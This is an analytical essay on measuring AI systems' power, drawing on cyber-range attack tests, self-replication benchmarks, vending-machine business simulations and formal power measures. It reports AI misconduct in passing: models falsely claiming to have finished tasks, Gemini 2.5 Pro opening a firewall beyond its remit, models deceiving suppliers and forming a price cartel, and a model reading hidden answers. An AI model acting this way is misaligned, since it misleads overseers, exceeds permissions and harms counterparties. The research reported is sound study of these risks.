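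Zero Energy, the harder network that AISI reported on in December 2026, had no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models found their own way through it, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. This is much stronger evidence of skill than three successes in ten on a weaker network.

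Even so, both models had help. The misconfigured router gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials, a starting position AISI calls "assumed compromise". The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, as well as a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation. Help Net Security reports that the network ran automated protection on its computers but had no security team, human or AI, to respond.

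In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, and provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

Some of the help would be easy to replace. The testers paid for the computing, for example, but the median cost of a successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone who could get access to the models without their safeguards could probably afford that. But an attacker can't arrange for there to be no security team.

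Testers also help an agent when they divide a long job into parts. AISI's *RepliBench* describes a set of tests for self-replication, in which an AI system spreads working copies of itself to other computers. The system would need to obtain its own weights, acquire money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep access to them without coming back under human control. The testers measure these abilities separately, often with simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors, so a model that fails to obtain money can still attempt the next test.

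Scores on these parts have risen quickly. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI compares models on 11 of its 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The tests are simplified, and a real system would have to complete several actions in sequence without being detected. The models did best on the early stages, obtaining computing power and money, and struggled with installing themselves and keeping their access.

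This unevenness makes an average misleading. Imagine a model that succeeds at four necessary stages with probabilities of 95%, 90%, 45% and 10%. Its average is 60%, but if the stages are independent and it has one chance at each, the probability that it completes all four is

$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.45 \times 0.10 \approx 0.04$$

The model's chance of success would be much higher if it could keep retrying a failed stage without being noticed. Separate tests of the parts don't establish whether it could.

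The original RepliBench results also counted a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Under this rule, a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts at a task will pass more often than not. The rule is reasonable for testing whether the model can do the task at all, but it would not reliably predict how the model would fare with a bank that froze its account after one suspicious application.

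According to AISI, a model that can't do every part of replication probably can't replicate by itself, but success on every part wouldn't guarantee that it could. Failing a part is therefore evidence that a model can't replicate by itself, as long as the model was trying. The testers saw some models claim to have finished tasks they had never begun, and others refuse once they noticed that the environment was simulated.

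The judgement that real-world success was unlikely is also getting old. The report dates from December 2025, when the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) described its contents as controlled tests rather than real-world use. The report is based on models from the summer before, so it is weak evidence about models released since.

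### Acting from weakness

All these causes make an agent's successes seem more impressive than they are, but sometimes acting at all is a sign that an agent lacks power. Lukes's Soviet-era voters are an example. He adds that refusing to act can be a sign of strength, as when the United States under George W. Bush declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Lukes also treats having to act as a disadvantage. One minister might get her policy through by threatening to resign, while another gets the same policy because nobody would think of opposing him. The second minister has more power over the matter, though an observer would have no action of his to record.

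A lack of skill can have a similar effect. Suppose an accounts office asks two agents, C and D, to find duplicate payments among 100,000 records. D sorts the records so that any duplicates end up next to each other, and finishes in a minute on the machine it already has. C doesn't think of sorting and tries to compare every payment with every other. That takes about five billion comparisons, which is more than its machine can handle. C rents four servers, gets permission to copy the whole archive onto them, creates an extra account to manage the work, and finishes the next day.

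C takes at least three power-seeking actions and D takes none. C also ends up with more servers and permissions. But D could have rented the servers too. Suppose it can also do everything else C can do, and more. Then D has the greater ability, and C gathered more only because it needed more. C may for now be able to do some things with its four servers that D can't do on one machine, but D could catch up in a few minutes by renting some.

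Defining power-seeking actions by what the task needs makes this confusion likely. If a skilled agent can do a task on one machine, the task doesn't need four servers, but a clumsy agent may need them. Its count then reflects both its lack of skill and any tendency to acquire resources. A tester could separate the two by checking whether C also rents servers for tasks it finds easy. If it does, clumsiness isn't the explanation.

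SysAdmin contains a possible real case. GPT-5 mini had the highest average score for acquiring resources, 0.037, while no other model scored above 0.008 in its ordinary runs. It was also one of the less successful administrators, completing only 20% of its tasks under the ordinary instructions. Azarm and colleagues report a clearer example from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was trying to diagnose a network fault, but permission errors blocked its attempts and it lacked the tools it needed, so it replaced the firewall's settings with ones that let everything through. In its notes, it described this as its best option without those tools.

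Weakness doesn't always raise the count, though. Grok 4 Fast, for example, had a count of zero. Agents that are weak at the job but persistent are the most likely to gather more than they need.

### What one success proves

Someone who relies on successes can reply that a success proves the agent had the ableness to do what it did in those conditions, even if the test had no defenders. A long run of failures could never prove that the agent lacked this ableness, since the next attempt might work.

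The reply is correct, provided the success was real. If Sol extracted the expected answer from hidden source code, its passing score proves that it could get the answer from there, but does not show whether it could have produced the answer itself.

Any conclusion drawn from a test should include the test's conditions. Mythos Preview's results in April show that the model could take over one undefended network when it already had access, instructions to attack and a budget of 100 million tokens. A criminal can supply most of those conditions by directing the model, paying for its tokens and, if he has bought a stolen password, giving it access. The owner of a small firm whose network nobody monitors therefore has reason to take the test almost at face value, while a bank with a security team on duty all night has less. Haigh noted that even Zero Energy, despite what its designers left out,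 may be more secure than many live company networks.

Discounting a success just because the test was easy would therefore be a mistake. In April, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview was able to attack well-defended systems, because it had not yet tested the model on one. This uncertainty was not evidence that such systems were safe from AI models. By December, two other models had broken into a much harder network in every run they completed, and nobody had yet tested them against a security team that fought back.

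## Is it a mistake to measure an AI's power by what it holds?

Measuring an AI system's power by its holdings alone is a mistake. A thousand dollars, a stock of computing time or an administrator's password can be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on what other people hold, what rules apply and whether the system knows how to use it. But a careful measurer could take all of that into account, and Keith Dowding thinks this would not be a mistake.

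### Dowding's defence of counting resources

Dowding's *Power, Capability and Ableness: The Fallacy of the Vehicle Fallacy* argues that we can measure power by resources as long as the measure is relational, meaning that it compares what an agent holds with what others hold. His example is money, whose power depends on how it is distributed. Suppose a woman has a million pounds. In a town where everyone else has a hundred pounds, she can outbid them all for every shop on the high street. In a town of millionaires, she may not be able to get one. Her bank balance is the same in both towns, but comparing it with everyone else's would reveal the difference in her power.

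Dowding (2003), in *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck*, had already defended this approach against Brian Barry, who measured power by how much opposition an agent could overcome. He accepts that there may be several equally good ways to define power, but claims that his own formulations produce fewer anomalies than Barry's and give empirical research a better foundation. His approach is practical because a researcher can count votes or money before anyone acts, but if a government has never met opposition, she has to guess how much it could overcome. In a later reply to commentators, Dowding says that we identify power in use by the change it brings about, and the power agents hold by their resources.

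Kenny's whisky example looks different from this point of view. A shopper who wants to know which of two bottles is more intoxicating compares the alcohol percentages on the labels, which measure the vehicle. The effect also depends on the drinker, but Dowding denies that people's reactions to alcohol are simply contingent. He traces differences between populations to whether their ancestors made water safe with alcohol or by other means, such as heating it. If he is right, someone who knows the strength of the drink and enough about the drinker can predict the effect.

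A chemist can show that sugar is soluble by putting a lump in water, or by working out from the chemistry of sugar and water that it would dissolve. *Power, Capability and Ableness* says that the experiment may well be easier than the theory for sugar, but not in every case. It certainly isn't easier for dangerous powers. Nobody wants to find out whether an AI system could shut down a power grid by letting it try on a real one. If an engineer could work out the answer from the system's credentials and the grid's defences, she would be right to use the vehicle to measure the power.

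A defender of Morriss's view can accept nearly all of this, because resources can be good evidence of a power without being the power itself. We can judge how intoxicating a whisky is from the alcohol percentage on its label only because we already know how alcohol affects people. If a drinker had taken a drug that blocked those effects, the whisky could not make him drunk, even though the percentage would be the same.

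The answer also depends on what counts as a resource. Dowding says he uses the word more broadly than the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin did, and he is willing to identify resources with the rules of a game, leaving aside what the players want. If an agent's skills and the rules it acts under are both resources, then a complete list of its resources will determine its power, but only because the list includes everything its power depends on. Kenny and Morriss were warning against measuring power by a much shorter list.

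The political scientist Pamela Pansardi calls Dowding's position reductionist and argues that we need a concept of power as well as a list of resources. One reason to agree is that without that concept, nobody could decide what belongs on the list. A stamp collection is a resource for raising money quickly, but not for winning a game of chess.

Theorists of justice have a similar disagreement. The economist Amartya Sen judges how well off people are by what they are able to do, while Dworkin judges it by their resources. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need a much larger income than her neighbour to get around the same town, so equal incomes would leave the two with unequal abilities. Dowding thinks that the abilities Sen has in mind reduce to individual power, and that Sen's account is therefore closer to Dworkin's than it looks.

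### Three shareholders

A vote among three shareholders illustrates what each side has to concede. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo hold 50, 49 and 1 of a company's 100 votes, and a motion needs 51 votes to pass. A shareholder is decisive in a winning coalition if the motion would fail without that shareholder's votes.

| Who votes yes | Votes | Result | Who is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 99 | Passes | Ana and Ben |
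| Ana and Cleo | 51 | Passes | Ana and Cleo |
| Ana, Ben and Cleo | 100 | Passes | Ana |
| Ben and Cleo | 50 | Fails | Nobody |

Nobody can pass a motion alone, so Ana is decisive in three winning coalitions, and Ben and Cleo are decisive in one each. Ben holds 49 times as many votes as Cleo but, by this count, has the same power. Ana holds only one more vote than Ben but is decisive three times as often.

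Morriss's side can fairly say that the number of votes is a poor guide to power here. But we worked out everyone's power from the three holdings and the quota, without watching anyone vote or asking what anyone wanted. Dowding defends this kind of measurement. His point about distribution also holds. If Ana sells one vote to Cleo, the three hold 49, 49 and 2, and any two of them can pass a motion. Each is then decisive in two coalitions, so Ben's power has doubled although he still has 49 votes.

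Now suppose nobody sells any shares, but the company raises the quota to 52. Ana and Cleo can no longer pass a motion together, so Cleo is never decisive, while Ana and Ben are each decisive in two coalitions. Comparing the three holdings would not reveal this change, because the quota doesn't belong to any shareholder. Dowding can account for the change by counting the rules as resources, but then the measurer has to know which rules matter.

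Some influences on power are easy to miss, such as the order of voting on a court where each judge has one vote and the majority decides. *Power, Capability and Ableness* cites studies of American state supreme courts which found that decisions go with the first voters more often when the judges vote in order of seniority than when they vote in reverse or random order. Voting order therefore affects the judges' power, even though they all have the same number of votes.

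Voting is also an unusually favourable case for Dowding because conversion is automatic. Conversion is the step from holding a resource to being able to produce an outcome with it. Cleo needs no skill to cast her vote, and the company secretary has to count it. When conversion is this reliable and the rules are known, a relational count of resources is a fully adequate measure of power. By contrast, an agent with money or a password can fail to convert it.

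### How analysts measure national power

Governments compare holdings that are much harder to convert. In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Kitchen (2026) warns against both fallacies. He says that scholars of international relations have avoided the exercise fallacy mainly by counting capabilities such as soldiers, weapons and money, which exposes them to the vehicle fallacy. Lukes used the Vietnam War to argue against equating power with weapons, but Kitchen uses it to argue against equating power with victories, since few people would say that the United States was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s.

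Some counts don't measure the resource properly. In 2014, Nigeria revised the basis of its GDP statistics, which raised its recorded GDP by 89%. Kitchen says many formulas for national power would have implied that the country had become almost twice as powerful. Military spending has a similar fault, because it goes up when a project runs over budget or when officials steal from it.

Kitchen also objects to adding up a country's resources into a single score. Most resources can't easily be converted into one another, and they have different effects, so any choice of weights is arbitrary. He recommends that analysts work on one domain at a time, meaning the aspect of another state's behaviour that a government wants to affect. Within each domain, they should ask how well their data measure the resource, and how likely the resource is to produce a given effect, under what conditions and at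 what cost. They also need to know whether the advantage comes from being ahead at all, from the size of the lead or from being close to the leader.

Kitchen recommends simulations such as war games to find out whether a state can convert an advantage into influence. A stronger but less committed state may win the first round and then become distracted, while its opponent keeps returning to the issue. Using a resource can also weaken it. The United States has used its central place in currency and payment networks to impose severe sanctions, which has prompted calls for alternative payment systems. A relational count could account for these effects only if it included each side's commitment and likely response.

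### Running a vending machine

Money is the easiest of an AI system's holdings to count. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests how well language models can make money running a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson present it partly as a test of the ability to acquire capital, which they say an AI system would need in many hypothetical dangerous scenarios.

The model starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It looks for wholesalers with a search engine and orders goods from them by email, and another language model writes the wholesalers' replies. A formula uses the price, the season, the weather and other factors to calculate how much customers buy. The model can't fill the machine itself, so it gives instructions to a second agent that stands in for a human worker. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model fails to pay the fee for ten days in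 a row. The score is the model's final net worth, which is its cash, the money still in the machine and the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, and one person played once for five hours.

| Player | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
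| Human | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

The averages don't show how much the runs differed. Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, so those three must have averaged about $3,400. o3-mini made much less on average but increased its net worth in four of its five runs. We can't say which model had more power to make money until we specify an amount. Sonnet was more likely to make thousands of dollars. o3-mini was slightly more likely to make a profit, though five runs are too few to be confident of that.

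In its shortest run, Sonnet wrongly believed that its orders had arrived, and failed to stock the machine. It decided to close the business, found that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to contact the FBI. Sonnet's lowest final net worth in any run was $476, so it still had nearly all the wealth it started with. But it couldn't use that wealth to build a profitable business, although it did so with the same amount in other runs.

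Net worth can also mislead when a run goes well. In its most profitable run, Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from its storage. The scoring valued all that stock at the price Sonnet had paid, whether or not Sonnet would have sold it. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than $500 in cash, and it wasn't the run with the highest net worth.

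Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* avoids this problem by scoring only the bank balance after a simulated year. It is also harder than the original because, as Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains, some suppliers are adversarial, some deliveries never come and customers demand refunds. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the table with an average of $15,515. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937. The gap between the two Claude models is much smaller than the margins Andon Labs gives for them ($2,094 and $1,181), so it is weak evidence of which is better at making money.

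Epoch AI also reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year. If that estimate is right, Astra makes about a quarter of what a skilled player could.

An agent's year-end balance is both a holding and a record of how well the agent did, and a reader can misinterpret it in either role. It has no value as a holding outside the game, because nobody can spend simulated dollars, and as a record of success it leaves out how the agent succeeded. *AutoVend* (2026), a more recent benchmark that tracks agents' performance at individual sites, was designed with this problem in mind. It states that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

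How an agent made its money affects whether it could make money elsewhere. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. Real suppliers might stop delivering to a customer who did this, or sue. The models' balances may therefore partly reflect how much the simulated suppliers tolerated.

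In the same post, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 on its own, Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537 and Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235. When the three competed at the same location, their averages fell to $10,530, $7,930 and $8,094, and Grok went from well ahead of Opus to slightly behind it. They competed in only four games, so the final gap between Grok and Opus could easily be chance.

Rivals can also help each other. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with its competitors in an earlier contest, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. This fits Dowding's view, quoted by Lukes and Haglund, that social power always depends on a coalition of mutual or allied interests. The cartel's members had more power over prices than any would have had alone, and their bank balances would not have shown it.

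The results from real businesses have been less impressive. Futurism describes a trial at the *Wall Street Journal* in which Claude ran a vending kiosk with a starting balance of $1,000. It bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that AI agents running seven vending machines had made over $14,000 in sales, but not in profits. The agents made all the business decisions, and the company's staff could restock the machines and do other physical jobs for a fee.

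Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets models invent their own businesses and compete to make a profit with real money. Among the businesses it lists, Same Day Funeral Programs had made two sales and lost $503, and Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177. Many new businesses lose money at first, so these figures don't show that the models can't make a profit.

Astra's $15,515 is therefore good evidence that it can manage stock, prices and negotiations over a long period. It's much weaker evidence that Astra could make $15,000 outside the simulation, where it would need a bank account, suppliers willing to deal with it and somebody to fill the machine.

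### Training compute and the EU threshold

Regulators need a measure they can apply before anyone has tested a model thoroughly, and some use computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so classes it as posing systemic risk, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). A cluster of 10,000 chips, each averaging $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, would pass that total in about 29 days.

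A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission, but may rebut the presumption by arguing that the model, exceptionally, doesn't pose systemic risks. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing such risks. The Act therefore treats computing power as evidence, and doesn't commit the vehicle fallacy. Someone would commit it by ranking models by the computing power used to train them and taking the result as a ranking of their power.

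Training compute is also an odd kind of holding, because the finished model no longer has it. If a pianist's parents spent a fortune on her lessons, that is some evidence that she plays well, but she can't spend the money now. But the computing time a model can use while it works is a resource in the ordinary sense, and two copies of the same model can have very different amounts of it.

A model trained with the threshold amount of compute becomes more capable as developers find ways to get the same performance from less training. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every year, then after five years a developer could match today's $10^{25}$-operation model with about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, far below the threshold. A run of $10^{25}$ operations would produce a much more capable model than it does now. The Act lets the Commission amend the threshold for this reason.

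More compute doesn't always mean a more capable model, even when the same developer released both models in the same year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out a few months earlier. GPT-5 still did better on most tests. If the estimate is right, ranking the two by compute would put them in the wrong order.

Dowding's approach suggests a relational threshold. For example, the law could cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. This would make sense for measuring a model's power to win customers from its rivals, but it would work badly for some of the harms that worry regulators. A model that can help someone make a dangerous virus doesn't become safer when a rival company releases a bigger model. Its power to cause an outbreak depends on how its help compares with the defences,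 such as the checks that companies make before they sell DNA. A relational measure therefore has to compare the agent with whatever resists it, which may not be other agents of the same kind.

### Permission and ability

We easily confuse access with power because we use the word "can" for both. An employee who says she can sign contracts may mean her firm allows her to, or that she knows how. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say that we need to consider both what an AI system is allowed to do and what it can cause. A system may have technical access beyond its authority, or influence a person who has the authority it lacks.

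Suppose a shipping firm allows an AI agent to reroute lorries but not ships. If the firm wrote this rule in a policy document but left the agent connected to the ships' controls, the agent can probably reroute ships too. If the agent's login for the lorry system has expired, it can't reroute lorries, although it still has permission. Even with permission and a working login, it may misunderstand the firm's codes and send every lorry to the wrong depot. An auditor who counted the agent's permissions would get the same number in all these cases.

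Lukes similarly says that we need to know both officials' formal powers and what they can actually do for us or to us if they choose, given their situation and character. A minister may have the legal right to close a hospital but be unable to do it because her party would remove her first.

Companies often try to limit an agent's power by requiring a person to approve what it does. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this works only if the reviewer has enough information, skill and time, and can refuse in practice. If a clerk approves all of an agent's payments without reading them, the agent has the power to make those payments, even though the clerk has the right to approve them. An agent's initial access may also be a poor guide to its later access, since its operators may give it a bigger role or it may obtain more resources itself.

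People can overestimate their own power over an AI system for the same reason. Sienicki and Sienicki describe organisations that keep the legal authority and the physical means to switch a system off, but find it increasingly difficult to do so because they have no workable alternative. For example, a hospital might use an AI system to plan its staff's shifts and no longer employ anyone who knows how to do it. The hospital would have the power to switch the system off, but not to do so and keep the wards properly staffed the following week, which is what its managers would want. Keeping a few people who could plan the shifts by hand would give it that power without changing its rights over the system.

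### A formula for effective power

Sienicki and Sienicki bring these factors together in an expression for what they call effective power:

$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{effective}} = F(\mathbf{c}, a, r, d, k; \eta)$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ stands for the system's relevant cognitive capabilities, $a$ for its autonomy, $r$ for its access to resources and $d$ for the authority people have delegated to it. Coordination and coupling, written $k$, include how the system works with others and how closely it is connected to them. The symbol $\eta$ stands for the surrounding environment, institutions and controls, including most of what opposes the system.

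The formula is a useful reminder that holdings only partly determine power. Coordination, for instance, affects what a group can do with its holdings. A thousand copies of a model with $100 each hold $100,000 in total, but none can buy a $50,000 server unless they can pool their money. Lukes and Haglund report that Dowding emphasises the same problem for people, arguing that a group may fail to secure its interests, even if nobody is trying to stop it, because its members can't organise themselves.

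But we can't yet use the formula to measure how much power any system has, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't claim that we can. They say that it specifies neither a calibrated scale nor a functional relationship, so we don't know how $F$ combines its inputs. The choice of $F$ can change which of two systems has more power. Suppose Agent G scores 8 for capability and 2 for resources, and Agent H scores 5 and 4. If $F$ adds the scores, G has more power, by 10 to 9. If $F$ multiplies them, H has more, by 20 to 16. If $F$ takes the lower score, H has twice as much power as G, and giving G more capability would make no difference.

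We also don't know how to assign the scores. A tester can count dollars, but autonomy and delegated authority have no obvious unit. The factors aren't independent either, since an agent with more capability may be able to get more resources or persuade people to give it more authority.

For the three shareholders, we can specify every term. Ben's resources are his 49 votes, the environment is the quota and the other shareholders' votes, and $F$ counts the winning coalitions in which he is decisive. His capability hardly matters, because casting a vote takes no skill. We could write down $F$ only because the company's rules define exactly how votes become decisions and we had already chosen passing a motion as the outcome of interest.

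Sienicki and Sienicki's formula doesn't include an outcome. An agent with $10,000 and a stolen password may have the power to empty a small firm's bank account but not to touch a central bank's reserves. Its capabilities and holdings are the same in both cases, so we couldn't tell from one figure for its effective power which of the two it can do.

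## Do formal measures of power avoid both fallacies?

Most formal measures of power avoid the exercise fallacy because they cover what an agent could bring about, whether or not it does. They don't count money or passwords either. But they usually describe the agent's position and assume the agent would use it perfectly, so they leave out conversion. When researchers estimated one of these measures for language models, they replaced the perfect agent with the model's observed behaviour, which brought back the risk of the exercise fallacy.

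### Turner's average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, which they call the dispositional view. They model the world as a set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to another state, possibly with some randomness. A goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number for how good it is. The power of a state is how well a perfect agent would do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

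$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the agent's current state, $R$ is a reward function and $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over $\mathcal{D}$, a probability distribution over reward functions. A reward is multiplied by the discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for each step the agent has to wait. The value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from $s$ onwards if it pursued $R$ as well as possible. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

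Suppose an agent is in a corridor where every door leads to a room that it can never leave. It has to go through one of them. The formula then reduces to the average reward of the best room. If the rewards are independent and each is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, one door gives an average of 1/2. With $n$ doors, the chance that every reward is below $x$ is $x^n$, so the average of the highest reward is

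$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

An agent with two doors to choose from therefore scores 2/3, and one with three scores 3/4. These scores don't depend on which door the agent later opens, so the measure avoids the exercise fallacy.

It also avoids the crudest form of the vehicle fallacy. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step without fail, its power in the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. An agent that can claim a free server in one step and give it back in the next therefore has almost the same power with the server as without it, although its holdings differ.

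Now suppose the agent chooses among the three doors at random. Its choice doesn't depend on its goal, so on average it gets 1/2, the same as if there were only one door. The formula still gives 3/4, because it measures the position under perfect play, regardless of which agent occupies it. Reading 3/4 as the random agent's own power would be something close to the vehicle fallacy, with the position as the vehicle.

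Turner and colleagues raise this problem themselves. One of the actions available to you is picking the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They give an example with two positions and an astronomical number of actions. In the left position, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. In the right position, one action leads to one end state, another action leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. With rewards distributed as before, a perfect agent has a power of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so its power on the right is only 1/2, which reverses the ranking.

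A second version of the measure assumes that the agent follows the best plan it knows of for each goal, rather than the best plan there is. This version is much closer to what we mean by an AI system's power. But calculating it requires knowing what the system would do if it had each goal, which is what testers are trying to find out.

Even the original measure can't be computed for a deployed model. Turner and colleagues provide code that computes it for small worlds without randomness, but nobody can list every state of an office network. The formula also treats the rules of the world as fixed, including how everyone else responds. If a security team would change the passwords after the first break-in, someone has to include that response in the rules beforehand.

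A state's measured power also depends on the choice of $\mathcal{D}$. If the only goal in the distribution were to be switched off, the switched-off state would have the most power. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues swap the rewards among the states in every possible way and compare the power of two states under each arrangement. If one state offers a copy of all the other's useful options, it has more power than the other in at least as many arrangements as it has less.

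The measure is also independent of propensity, even for a perfect agent. In another of their examples, one path leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to one with a power of 2/3, yet the first path is best for only a third of goals. The first path gives access to one more end state, but it is a detour for an agent that wants either of the others. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the theorems about when agents tend to seek power to many kinds of imperfect decision-maker. Those theorems concern what agents are likely to do, so they don't establish how much power a particular agent has.

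### Tarsney's power relations

We could avoid choosing a distribution of goals by giving up on a single number. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares positions directly. He represents a position as a decision tree, with branches for the agent's choices and for chance events, and a final outcome at the end of each path. A strategy, which is a plan for every choice in the tree, gives each outcome a probability. Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery, and writes $\mathcal{L}(t)$ for all the lotteries that an agent at the start of tree $t$ could obtain. On his simplest relation, inclusion, tree $t_i$ gives at least as much power as tree $t_j$ if it offers every lottery that $t_j$ does:

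$$t_i \succcurlyeq t_j \iff \mathcal{L}(t_j) \subseteq \mathcal{L}(t_i)$$

A stricter relation, interiority, requires the smaller set to lie inside the larger one without touching its edge. An agent with the larger set can then do better than any option in the smaller one, whatever it wants, as it might with more money or computing power. Two other relations let us swap the outcomes' labels before comparing the sets. Under these, someone who can choose between tea and coffee has as much power as someone who can choose between soup and salad.

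Like Turner's measure, these relations depend on the available strategies, not the one the agent follows. They also handle the lottery ticket better. Chance branches can represent the agent's ignorance, so if it doesn't know the winning number, every ticket gives it the same tiny probability of winning. Tarsney shows that free information never shrinks the set of lotteries an agent can obtain and may enlarge it. But he still assumes that the agent will find and carry out the best strategy in the tree, and a clumsy agent might not.

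Many positions can't be ranked by any of the four relations. Tarsney notes that most choices close off some possibilities while keeping others open, so inclusion rarely holds. He also proves that no complete ranking could always identify the option that an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. To prove this, he compares two positions, illustrated here with four outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the probability of a good outcome for two agents with different goals.

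| Agent | Strike out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three good outcomes, one bad) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one good outcome, three bad) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection from the worst outcome, while the second wants a better chance of the best one. We can't say which position gives more power without knowing something about what the agent is likely to want.

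Turner's formula gives both positions the same score, 0.6. Four rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and put in order average 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. An agent that strikes out the worst gets the average of the other three, which is 0.6. An agent that favours the best gets half of 0.8 plus a sixth of each of the others, which is also 0.6. The tie results from the uniform distribution. The first position would score higher if most outcomes were nearly as good as the best, and the second would if most were nearly as bad as the worst. Tarsney considers another score, the highest probability that the agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all sets of outcomes. The two positions tie on this score too, at about 0.65. It seems better to admit that two positions can't be ranked than to report a tie that depends on the scoring.

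Tarsney's relations treat other people's behaviour as part of the tree. He imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are all so deferential that if any one asked for different toppings, the rest would go along. Each has absolute power over the pizza, because each could bring about any outcome with certainty. In Morriss's terms this is ableness, and a single stubborn friend would take it away from everybody. The relations are therefore only as informative as the tree. If the tree leaves out a bank's fraud team, an AI agent will appear to have power that it lacks.

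Inclusion can be useful even though nobody could write out the full tree for a deployed model. If an operator gives a model an extra permission and changes nothing else, the model can still do everything it could before by not using the permission. Its power therefore can't have fallen, but we don't know whether it has risen or by how much.

### Empowerment

A third measure needs no goals at all. The computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 under the name of empowerment, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) states their definition as

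$$\mathcal{E}_H(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S_H \mid S_0 = s)$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of $H$ actions, $S_0$ is the starting state and $S_H$ is the state after the last action. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits someone would learn about the agent's actions by seeing the final state. The distribution $p(a)$ gives the probability of choosing each action sequence, and the formula takes the highest value over all such distributions.

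Suppose an agent is in a lift with buttons for four floors. If it presses each button equally often, the floor where it gets out reveals which button it pressed, which is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information. More generally, in a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A second button for one of the four floors would add nothing. If every button sent the lift to a random floor, the agent would still visit all four floors, but its empowerment would be zero.

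Suppose instead that the lift works and the agent always goes to the ground floor. Anyone who knew its habits could predict its choices, so they reveal nothing. Its empowerment is still two bits, since it could have chosen differently. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) states that the measure covers an agent's potential actions, and *Empowerment* (2013) adds that even an agent built to seek empowerment need not choose its actions in the way that attains the maximum. The definition therefore avoids the exercise fallacy completely.

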